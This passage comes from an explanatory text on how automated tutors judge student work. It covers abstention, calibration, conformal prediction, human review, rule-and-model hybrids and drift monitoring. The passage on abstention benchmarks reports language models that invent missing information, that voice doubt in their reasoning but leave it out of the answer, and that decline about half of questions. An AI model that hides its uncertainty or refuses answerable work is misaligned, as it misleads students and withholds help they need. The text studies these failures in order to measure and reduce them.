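Since no test covers every surprise, it would help if a tutor could decline to judge work it cannot assess reliably. This is called abstention, and it includes asking the student a question or calling a person. Andes and DEBUGGY could abstain when a student's work matched none of their rules. A program that learned from examples produces a verdict for any input, so its developers need another sign that a verdict may be unreliable.

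### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Student work is unfamiliar to a tutor when it differs from the examples the tutor was trained or tested on. A tutor is uncertain when its output does not clearly favour one verdict, for instance when it gives two diagnoses similar probabilities. It is wrong when its verdict or diagnosis is false. Developers use unfamiliarity and uncertainty to predict errors because the three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

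Suppose a company has tested its tutor only on American pupils, and a child solves 402 − 157 by adding ten to both numbers. The method is unfamiliar, but the tutor checks the arithmetic and correctly accepts 245 with high confidence. The wrong answer 355 is familiar, but two different bugs can produce it. The tutor may assign them probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, pick the likelier one, and be right despite its uncertainty. Another child, who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, writes 487 − 152 = 335. This answer is familiar and correct, and the tutor confidently credits him with a skill he lacks.

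*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by ambiguity in what the student wrote from uncertainty caused by the model's limited knowledge. A better model reduces only the second kind, so the answer 355 would remain ambiguous.

### Signs that a verdict may be unreliable

The classic way to detect unfamiliar input is to check the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label. The classifier computes a score z for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities with p(y) = e^z(y) / Σ e^z, where the sum runs over all labels. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, the program treats the input as unfamiliar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this as a simple method for others to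 improve on. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with naming out-of-distribution detection and says the method was still not easy to beat five years later.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that the probability is misleading on its own, because classifiers often give high probabilities to wrong labels. *Igeood* (2022) makes the same criticism. One reason is that the formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the classifier that had to call 255 either "correct" or "smaller from larger" gives those labels scores of −9 and −5, the second label gets 98 percent. It also gets 98 percent if the scores are 1 and 5, from an answer that fits much better. The probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot show that every label fits badly.

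Measuring distance from the training examples avoids that problem. A program converts each piece of work into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far new work is from the nearest examples. An answer far from all of them is treated as unfamiliar, whatever label the classifier assigns. But the result depends on what the numbers represent. A correct explanation in unusual English may be far from every example, while the 335 from the child with the bug has exactly the same numbers as the correct answers.

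Developers can ask a language model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. If the model marks a solution right three times and wrong twice, its judgement is evidently uncertain. Developers can also ask the model to rate its confidence, say from 1 to 10. Both methods work even when the company behind the model reveals nothing about its training data.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested these methods on seven openly available models that graded students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. When the models graded each answer five times, all five verdicts agreed in 89.5 percent of cases. Yet the models were wrong on 22 to 31 percent of answers, depending on the collection and model size. Even if every split vote was wrong, more than a tenth of all verdicts must have been both unanimous and wrong.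 Stated confidence and the probability of the verdict were also mostly high, with 86 percent of values above 0.8.

### Calibration

A tutor's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tutor is right. For example, 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a tutor gives 100 verdicts. It is 90 percent confident in 60 of them and gets 75 percent of those right, and it is 60 percent confident in the other 40 and gets 65 percent of those right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

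Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues and Cong and colleagues both compared ways of obtaining a confidence score for grading, and ranked them differently.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Calibration error, Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Probability of the verdict | 0.235 | 0.096 |

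The results probably differ because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw scores, while Cong and colleagues first rescaled each score using answers that people had marked. If a model's scores are all too high by a similar amount, rescaling removes most of the error. A developer with a few hundred marked answers therefore has less reason to prefer stated confidence than a developer with no marked answers. The probability of the verdict did worst in both studies.

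In temperature scaling, a common rescaling method, the program divides all the label scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If two labels have scores that differ by 4, the higher one gets 98 percent without scaling. With T = 2 it gets 88 percent, though it still ranks first. Developers choose the T that gives the smallest calibration error on marked examples.

The right T varies from course to course. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to grade exam answers. The best T was 1.8 for engineering questions, where the model was overconfident, but 0.34 for a data-mining course, where its confidence was too low and had to be raised. Using either value in the other subject would have shifted the model's confidence in the wrong direction.

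Calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If a tutor is right 75 percent of the time and assigns 75 percent confidence to every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which verdicts to doubt. To show that, the scores need to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The best-calibrated model that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, stated higher confidence in a right verdict than in a wrong one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

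### What a flag is worth

Suppose that students give a tutor 1,000 answers, 50 of which are unfamiliar. A detector catches 80 percent of the unfamiliar answers and also flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 40 unfamiliar answers and 95 familiar ones, so only about 30 percent of its 135 flags are right. Most of the flags are wrong because unfamiliar answers are rare, as was also the case with flawed reasoning behind right answers.

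Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. The table compares this detector with illustrative stricter and looser settings.

| Setting | Unfamiliar answers flagged (of 50) | Familiar answers flagged (of 950) | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 19 | 44 | 57% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Loose | 48 | 380 | 428 | 11% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 15 more unfamiliar answers but adds 76 false alarms, or about five per extra catch. Moving from middle to loose catches eight more but adds 285 false alarms, or about 36 per extra catch. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. Asking students five needless questions may be acceptable for one more catch, but interrupting a teacher needlessly 36 times probably is not.

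The reliability of a flag also depends on how many of a class's answers are unfamiliar. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were unfamiliar, the middle setting would flag 240 of them and 70 others, so 77 percent of its flags would be right. But it would miss 60 unfamiliar answers instead of 10. A developer who looked only at the share of correct flags would conclude that the detector worked better in the class where it missed more unfamiliar answers.

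Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar work would miss many of the tutor's errors. The brittle tutor described earlier judges 96 percent of familiar work and 40 percent of unfamiliar work correctly. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unfamiliar, it makes 30 mistakes on those and 38 on the other 950. A detector that flagged only the 50 unfamiliar answers would prevent 30 of the 68 mistakes, but it would also withhold 20 correct verdicts. The remaining 38 mistakes are on familiar work, where only a sign of uncertainty could help, and the tutor may not be uncertain about those answers.

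### Judging only some of the work

In selective prediction, a tutor gives a verdict if its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of answers it judges, and the error rate is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. A tutor that judges 600 of 1,000 answers and gets 30 of them wrong has a coverage of 60 percent and an error rate of 5 percent. Either number alone is misleading, since a tutor can reach almost any error rate by judging very few answers.

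When the target error rate is low, a model may be able to grade only a small share of answers. In experiments by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the best runs reached an error rate of 5 percent only when the model graded no more than about 11 to 20 percent of the answers.

Cong and colleagues did considerably better by adding information about the answers themselves. They took elementary science answers from SciEntsBank, set aside a tenth that people had marked, and grouped those by meaning. For each group they calculated the entropy of the marks, which is 0 when every answer has the same mark and 1 when the marks split evenly. They then gave each new answer the entropy of the nearest group. A second program combined this value with the three confidence scores and the length of the answer. The language model alone was right on 70 percent of the answers. After the researchers discarded the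 40 percent with the lowest combined confidence, it was right on about 90 percent of the rest.

If the whole set averages 70 percent and the accepted part 90, the model was right on only about 41 percent of the rejected answers, which is worse than a coin toss. The combined score evidently reflects where this model tends to err, as learned from answers that people had marked on the same questions. That is a good use of a few hundred marks, but it is little evidence of how the score would handle unfamiliar work. The marked answers had the same mix as the test answers, and an answer unlike any of the groups would still get the value of the nearest group.

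Raikote and colleagues tested a confidence threshold on questions that were new to the model. They measured agreement with human grades on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count for more. On the data-mining exam, which mixed familiar and new questions, agreement was 0.88 for the 35 percent of grades that the program accepted and 0.54 for the rest. On elementary science, where every question was new, they graded four batches and retrained the model after each. In the second batch, agreement was 0.76 for accepted grades and 0.25 for rejected ones. In the third, it was 0.41 and 0.33, so the threshold barely separated good grades from bad. The researchers attribute this to a temporary shift in that batch. A program that relied on the threshold would still have accepted 43 percent of its grades, with no sign that they had become much worse.

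Conformal prediction offers a guarantee in place of a hopeful threshold. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The procedure for a tutor that names bugs might go as follows:

1. People label 99 pieces of student work that the classifier did not learn from.
2. For each piece, the program subtracts from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high result means that the truth surprised the classifier.
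3. The program sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For new work, the program keeps every label whose result would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 to the two bugs that could produce the answer 355, the set contains both, and the tutor has a good reason to ask another question. If the set contains only one label, the tutor can act on that diagnosis.

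The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, though the sets will then be large. If the new piece of work comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that it falls among the lowest 90. Under distribution shift, such as when the new work comes from children who use a different method, the places are no longer equally likely, and the true chance may be far below 90 percent. The set also cannot contain a bug that is missing from the list of labels.

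The guarantee is also an average. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 92 percent of familiar work and 52 percent of unfamiliar work. If 5 percent of a school's work is unfamiliar, the overall rate is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52, or the guaranteed 90 percent. If 30 percent is unfamiliar, the rate is 80 percent. The guarantee is of little use in either school to a child whose method is new to the tutor, because the sets contain the right label for only 52 percent of such work.

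### Language models that answer anyway

A tutor built on a language model can say in plain words that it cannot tell. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do so, using 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise or have an unknown answer. Others leave out something essential, such as a question about a dog's dose of medicine that gives the milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Any response that avoided a definite answer counted as abstention, including a request for the missing detail.

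The 20 models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and badly on most of the others. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training to reason at length made two models abstain 24 percent less often on average. They abstained less even on mathematics, where the training had made them better at solving ordinary problems. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. A student therefore cannot always tell from the answer that a model was uncertain.

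The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but researchers found the same weakness in later models of modest size. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with people. Although their instructions warned that information might be missing, the models abstained less reliably than the people did. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also larger than in versions of the same models without the reasoning training. The models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. Training that rewarded them for stopping at that point improved their abstention by 14.7 percent on average and shortened their reasoning by 44 percent.

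One explanation is that training rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5 percent chance of success is better than admitting ignorance. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave abstention a value c between 0 and 1. A model then does best to answer only when its chance of being right is greater than c, so with c = 0.8 the chance must be above 80 percent. In practice, ordinary training with this reward could lead a model to abstain every time, because a model that never attempts a problem gets no signal that it might have succeeded. The researchers changed the training objective to preserve that signal.

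On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of attempts, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 21 percent of the original answers were right, the cautious model must have abstained on about three quarters of the problems or more. That would suit someone checking proofs but might not suit a student who came for help.

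The strongest current models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent, and had a net score of 46. The score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly, about 59 percent, but had a higher net score of 54 because it got only about 5 percent wrong. Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a wrong answer in 4 percent of the cases where it did not give a right one. Current models can therefore abstain well, at least on facts, but a buyer cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether it does. *Behold Mythos!* reported the same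 pattern in Claude Fable 5, which led on recall but ranked 15th on avoiding wrong answers.

Abstaining is easier to define for facts than for a student's work, because a model can either recall the year of a treaty or not, while a wrong subtraction is always partly informative. The closest equivalent to student work in *AbstentionBench* is a question with missing context, a type the tested models struggled with. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested systems on questions about images, the closest equivalent to a photographed worksheet, and none scored above 65 percent on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions.

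Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models to predict things that nobody can know in advance, such as match results and rainfall, and found that a single instruction could make their actions match their own judgment of what was knowable. A tutor's developer can add such an instruction quickly, but it can describe only the situations the developer has anticipated.

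### When several models agree

If one model's confidence is a poor guide, a developer might ask several models from different companies and trust a diagnosis when they agree. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 moments when a pupil had answered incorrectly, taken from conversations with human tutors at Third Space Learning, which teaches mathematics online. Two researchers independently assigned each error to one of five causes, or recorded that the conversation did not contain enough information to tell. They disagreed on 29 and settled those by discussion, without seeing the models' labels.

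GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then labelled the same moments. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.52 to 0.60, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was higher, from 0.76 to 0.78. The three models' majority vote scored 0.57 against the researchers' labels, no better than the best single model.

Taking a majority vote helps only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, and the developer pays for three models without gaining any accuracy over one. Here the models shared a bias. Whatever the true cause of a pupil's error, their most common mistake was to diagnose a conceptual gap, meaning that the pupil had a wrong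 mathematical idea.

The models gave a diagnosis even when there was nothing to diagnose. One pupil had correctly stated two steps of a division when the recording became unclear, and the final answer could not be made out. The researchers withheld a diagnosis, but all three models chose a conceptual gap. The researchers found too little information in 21 of the 100 moments, while each model gave that answer in only 9 or 10. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

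Other figures rest on very few cases. The 100 moments included 45 conceptual gaps, 21 with too little information, 14 where the pupil expressed uncertainty and 8 where the pupil used numbers from another problem. Only six were slips in carrying out a correct method, and another six were wrong choices of operation. The models labelled 22 percent of the slips correctly and 61 percent as conceptual gaps. Three models each labelled six slips, so these percentages are 4 and 11 labels out of 18, and because the models tended to agree, the 18 labels contain hardly more information than six. The result is more credible than six cases alone would make it, because it matches the earlier finding that language models explain slips as mistaken beliefs.

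Part of the agreement may also come from the set-up, because all three models received the same definitions and the same 17 worked examples. The researchers' labels are also open to doubt, since the two researchers often disagreed at first. But neither point makes agreement a sign of correctness. If shared instructions can make models agree, the same will happen when a tutor's maker sends one prompt to three models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model set to its highest reasoning effort, matched the researchers no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

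### Asking instead of judging

A tutor that declines to judge an answer should usually still respond. A student who writes 355 learns nothing from getting no reply. If the tutor sets 62 − 44 next, it can find out which bug caused the error, and the student gets useful practice. Asking the student to explain a step may reveal even more, because the student may describe a method that the tutor has no label for.

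A tutor can also judge part of a student's work and abstain on the rest. If a student answers 355 for 402 − 157, the answer is certainly wrong and only the reason is uncertain. The tutor can say that the answer is too large and ask how the student dealt with the tens column, without naming a cause. If a student solves the problem as 405 − 160, the tutor can confirm that the answer is right and let the teacher decide whether the method suits the exercise.

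Whether a tutor should ask the student a question depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. If a wrong diagnosis wastes five minutes on the wrong lesson and a question settles the matter in half a minute, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 10 percent. If abstaining instead meant waiting ten minutes for a teacher, acting on the best guess would be quicker however doubtful the diagnosis. A tutor should therefore have a low threshold for asking a question and a higher one for interrupting a teacher. In the example of 1,000 answers, the middle setting would produce 95 needless questions, which would take less than 50 minutes in total. If the tutor declined to judge those 95 answers instead, it would leave 95 students without help on work it could probably have judged.

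A wrong diagnosis may do worse harm than wasting time. Cohn and colleagues also interviewed three experienced teachers and tutors. One warned that pupils may come to believe they are bad at mathematics if they are repeatedly corrected for misunderstanding something when they had only slipped. Another pointed out that reteaching a skill the pupil already has holds up the class.

Abstaining can reduce false answers, but doing it often has drawbacks. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compares two small models that each answered 38.8 percent of questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers to 30 percent and Gemma-2-9B to 59 percent, almost entirely because Llama abstained more. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. A student whose tutor did that would soon stop asking, or turn to a chatbot that always replies. *KGHaluBench* recommends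 "constructive abstention", in which the model explains how to find a reliable answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores the clarification a model gives after declining, which earlier tests of abstention did not measure. For tutors, this score may matter more than the abstention rate, since two tutors can abstain equally often but differ completely in whether the student knows what to do next.

Questions can also tire students, as Eedi's human tutors noticed when they edited its model's messages. And if a tutor asks "How did you get that?" only when it suspects an error, students will learn that the question means they are wrong, and some will abandon correct work. Occasionally asking about familiar, correct answers would weaken that association. It would also sometimes catch a student like the one who gets 335 by a faulty rule, whose work a detector would not flag.

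A tutor that abstains should not record the answer as a mistake, or it may assign practice that the student does not need. It can instead weight the two estimates from the earlier knowledge-tracing example, 0.82 after a right answer and 0.11 after a wrong one, by its calibrated confidence that the unusual solution is valid. If that confidence is 70 percent, the new estimate is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.61. The tutor could also leave the estimate unchanged until the student answers the follow-up question.

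## Safeguards in deployed tutors

Deployed tutors do not always abstain when they should, so their makers add other safeguards, such as having someone check a tutor's messages or choosing problems that reveal more about a student's method.

### Human review

The most cautious safeguard is for a person to approve every message before the student sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes how Eedi tested LearnLM this way for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When students made a mistake, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM with a human supervisor. The same 17 qualified teachers worked as both tutors and supervisors.

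The supervisors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. After a supervised LearnLM chat, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a hint. The observed difference between the two kinds of chat was 5.5 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that supervised LearnLM was not much worse than a human tutor, but only suggestive evidence that it was better.

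The researchers found five factual errors in the 926 drafts that supervisors had edited. In one, LearnLM's draft misstated a student's answer to a probability question as "certain", and the supervisor corrected it to "impossible". Five is a minimum because the review didn't cover drafts that supervisors sent unchanged, which may also have contained errors.

LearnLM also had little chance to encounter an unanticipated error in the trial. The questions were multiple choice, and the platform gave the model the misconception associated with each wrong option. If a student chose an option for some other reason, the model would have received the wrong diagnosis.

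A supervised trial cannot show how a tutor would do alone, because the students never saw the drafts that supervisors rejected. A typical chat had about eight drafts, so if edits fell at random, only about 9 percent of chats would have had no edits (0.744⁸). The true share is likely to be higher because edits probably clustered in the difficult chats, but an unsupervised tutor would do worst in those chats. Each edit also affects the rest of the conversation, because the student answers the supervisor's version and the model writes its next draft from the corrected exchange. To measure the model's own performance, researchers would need another group of students who received its drafts unedited.

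Review is also expensive. After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors played students and six supervised or taught them. A supervised chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, but a tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3. This raised the number of chats per hour from 35 to 41 and lowered the cost of each from about £1.00 to £0.86. The supervisor's pay makes up over 99 percent of the £0.86, and computing less than half a penny, so a company has a strong incentive to drop review once errors seem rare.

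Rare errors are also hard for people to catch. At the rate recorded in the trial, a supervisor would see one factual error in about 720 drafts, and would struggle to read them all with full attention. A company could ask people to review only the drafts for which the tutor's confidence is low, but then high-confidence errors would reach students unreviewed. Supervisors also have gaps in their knowledge. One who had never seen children subtract by adding ten to both numbers might wrongly change a draft that accepted this valid method.

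### Combining rules with a language model

Writing a message for every expected error is especially laborious for open-ended questions, where students can go wrong in many ways, as *Can Large Language Models Replicate ITS Feedback on Open-Ended Math Questions?* (2024) points out. A language model can respond to any answer, but its judgment is less dependable, so some developers combine it with rules.

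One safeguard is to have a conventional program diagnose the error, so that the language model only has to put the diagnosis into words. *Software Engineering Educational Experience in Building an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2023) describes a programming tutor of this kind. A repair program finds changes that would fix the student's code and marks where the errors are. The language model receives the assignment, the code and the repairs, and writes a hint that does not reveal the answer.

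When a language model explains errors identified by a separate diagnostic program, it repeats that program's mistakes. If a subtraction tutor's rules attribute an answer of 355 to always taking the smaller digit from the larger, the model will clearly explain that error to a child who instead forgot to reduce the next column after borrowing. The child may find this explanation more convincing than a stock message and so have more trouble seeing that it doesn't apply.

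In the reverse arrangement, rules handle the work they recognise and a language model responds to the rest. *Generating in-context, personalized feedback for intelligent tutors with large language models* (Reddig, Arora and MacLellan, 2025) tested GPT-4 in this role on students' errors from a college algebra tutor. GPT-4 diagnosed a range of errors well, but 35 percent of its hints were too general, were incorrect or gave the answer away. The test covered students' errors in general, so hints for errors that no rule covers could be worse. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4.

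Reddig and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the hints were helpful, and only 35 percent passed. If 65 percent of the hints were acceptable, a tutor that showed only the hints that passed would withhold at least 30 acceptable hints out of every 100. Students would then get no specific help with most of their errors.

A more basic problem is that correct work can match no rule. If the rules send 405 − 160 to the language model as an error, the model will look for a mistake that is not there. The tutor can avoid this by checking the mathematics before it asks the model for an explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) used such a check for equations about fences. The program compared equations numerically and accepted any equivalent to the expected one. A student could write 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 or simplify it to x + y = 255, and nobody had to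 list the second form.

Even so, the researchers had to anticipate some alternatives. One problem described a rectangular field with a river along one side but did not specify whether that side was x or y. The program therefore had to accept two equations that are not equivalent, x + 2y = 200 and 2x + y = 200. A numerical check also cannot assess a written explanation or show whether a student reached the right equation by sound reasoning.

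### Answer keys and second opinions

Giving a language model the correct solution prevents some errors, but not all. In the Munich statistics exam, where GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions, Herklotz and colleagues found errors in the feedback on 25 of the 38 exercises. Many were single wrong words or bad translations, but some comments explained statistical concepts incorrectly. Even with an answer key, the model has to work out what the student did, and a key with only one method is little help when the student used another.

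Developers can also have a second model check the first one's feedback. Whether this helps depends on how good the feedback already is, because a better tutor leaves the checker fewer bad messages to repair and more good ones to spoil. If a fraction a of the tutor's messages is good, and the checker repairs a fraction r of the bad messages but spoils a fraction s of the good ones, the fraction of good messages changes by (1 − a)r − as. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a tutor whose messages are good 60 percent of the time gains 14 percentage points, while a tutor at 85 percent loses 1 point and one at 95 percent loses 7.

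Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Hurts*, looked for this pattern using the same seven models and much the same set-up as the earlier logic experiment. The "tutor", like the "peer" in that experiment, saw only the best next step, while the "teacher" and "judge" also saw its justification. The judge could rewrite the tutor's feedback, and this time the simulated student could revise its step after feedback. The table shows how often the student gave the best next step.

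| Model | Before feedback | After tutor | After teacher | After judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 43% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-o3 | 25% | 48% | 61% | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 24% | 38% | 42% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 46% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 77% | 84% | 80% |

Yasir and colleagues report that checking lowers the scores of the most reliable models by 4 to 6 points, measured against the teacher. Compared with the unchecked tutor, the judge lowered Gemini's score by only 1 point and raised DeepSeek's by 3. But the judge also had information that the tutor lacked, so its advantage over the tutor does not come only from checking the feedback. The comparison with the teacher is fairer because both had the full solution. In that comparison, the judge did better with the first five models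 and worse with Gemini and DeepSeek. A developer with a strong model should therefore probably give the solution to the model that writes the feedback, rather than to another model that rewrites it.

Three experienced instructors rated a small sample of the feedback. Weak tutors often repeated the student's mistaken rule, an error the judge could correct. When the tutor was reliable, the judge's changes tended to make the feedback more abstract, so the student had less to act on.

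The scores probably overstate how well the teacher and the judge performed, since feedback that gave away the next step would count as a success. The instructors found that the teacher did this most often. Each model also played the student it was helping, so a "strong" tutor always had a strong student. The pattern comes from only two strong models, both old by late 2026. It is best taken as a reason to measure whether a checker helps before adding one.

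### Choosing problems that expose errors

Some ambiguity comes from the problem rather than the tutor. For example, two different bugs give 355 for 402 − 157. One child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so the ones column is 7 − 2 = 5. Another borrows without reducing the next column, so the ones column is 12 − 7 = 5. The answers match because the digits differ by exactly five in both columns that need borrowing. Changing one of those digits can make the two bugs give different answers.

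| Procedure | 402 − 157 | 402 − 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 245 | 235 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 355 | 365 |
| Borrows but never reduces the next column | 355 | 345 |
| Borrows from the hundreds but leaves ten in the tens column | 255 | 245 |
| Adds ten to the units without taking it from anywhere | 255 | 245 |

A computer can search for such problems. For each candidate, it runs the correct procedure and every bug in the catalogue. It discards the problem if any bug gives the right answer, as smaller-from-larger does on 487 − 152. Among the rest, it gives priority to problems on which the bugs give different wrong answers. With 110 bugs and 1,000 candidates, this takes 111,000 subtractions, which is trivial for a computer.

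A tutor can't distinguish some bugs by choosing different digits. The last two in the table both amount to treating 402 as 412, so they give answers that are ten too high whatever number the student subtracts. Even 402 − 107 doesn't distinguish them if the student carries the extra digit. The tutor then has to look at the written working or ask the student.

The method works only for errors in the catalogue, but varying the problems can help catch others. Suppose an unlisted bug gives the right answer on one problem in five. It will go undetected on three problems in a row only 0.8 percent of the time if its right answers are independent, but every time if all three problems share the feature that hides it, such as needing no borrowing. Beginners need problems without borrowing at first, so this kind of selection is better suited to testing whether a student has mastered a skill than to early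 practice.

### Watching for drift

A tutor that worked well in testing can still become less accurate through drift, distribution shift that builds up in use as new schools join, textbooks change, and students find new ways to use the software. No one measured how the old gaming detectors decayed for 16 years, but a developer can check for warning signs every week.

For a rule-based tutor, the simplest warning sign is the share of answers that match no rule. Suppose this share is normally 4 percent and students submit 2,000 answers a week. The developer then expects about 80 unmatched answers, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 106. If a class that learned another method of subtraction joins, and 18 of its 30 answers match no rule, the weekly total rises to about 97, which is too low to raise an alarm. At the normal rate, however, that class would have only one or two unmatched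 answers. Developers therefore need to monitor each school or class as well as the total.

A language-model tutor has no category for unmatched work, so its maker has to rely on other signs, such as how often the tutor abstains, students protest, or teachers overrule it. These signs don't reveal errors that nobody notices. To find those, people have to check a random sample of the tutor's verdicts, which is slow, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 93 percent of 200 sampled verdicts are right, the true figure could easily be 90 or 96 percent.

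A tutor's behavior can change when the company behind its language model releases a new version. The tutor's maker can keep a private set of marked student work and test each new version on it before switching. The set should include valid but unusual methods and odd errors, since a new model may do better on ordinary work but be more likely to reject a correct method that is unfamiliar.

### Finding misconceptions nobody listed

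Developers can also use logs of unrecognised work to extend a tutor's catalogue. BUGGY's developers did this by hand. *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025) used language models to look for misconceptions in several programs by the same student. In the paper's example, a student writes a Python program to multiply the numbers from 1 to n, but the loop starts at 0. The student may believe that Python's `range(n)` starts at 1, or may have typed `i` instead of `i + 1`. If the same error turns up in several programs, a false belief becomes the more likely explanation.

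The researchers built a test from 67 misconceptions, including three they invented to see how models would handle unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote correct programs so that they showed a given misconception, and the researchers grouped these programs into sets of four to eight. The best method gave a model the whole set at once and diagnosed the misconception correctly for 82 percent of the sets. Diagnosing each program separately and taking the most common diagnosis reached 78.5 percent at best. For one invented misconception, a false belief about vowels in names, accuracy was only 48 percent.

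The best model also proposed 41 misconceptions that were not on the list and that passed validation, such as the belief that Python's two division operators are interchangeable. This is promising, but the same model had written the errors into the programs, so these were not misconceptions held by real students. Al-Hossami and Bunescu leave tests on real students' programs to future work.

Models also reported misconceptions in correct work. The best one was right on 93.3 percent of the sets with a misconception but on only 59.3 percent of those without one. At those rates, in a class of 100 where 20 students have a misconception, it would correctly flag about 19 students and wrongly flag about 33. The false alarms matter less if the developer uses the results to build a catalogue rather than to correct students directly, because a person can review the proposed entries first, starting with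 those that recur among many students.

That review also prevents a feedback loop. Suppose a tutor wrongly rejects 405 − 160, logs it as an error, and is later trained on the log. The next version will reject the method more confidently. The share of unrecognised work will also fall, so the tutor will appear to have improved.

### Correcting errors without naming them

Some kinds of teaching depend less on the tutor's diagnosis. For example, after a wrong answer, the tutor can ask smaller questions until the student reaches the right answer. Asher and colleagues tested this with 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Everyone attempted three practice problems. After each, one group saw only the correct equation and another also read a general explanation. A third group read this explanation and a personalised account of their error, written by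 Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth discussed each error with the same model, which asked guiding questions and revealed the answer only after six replies.

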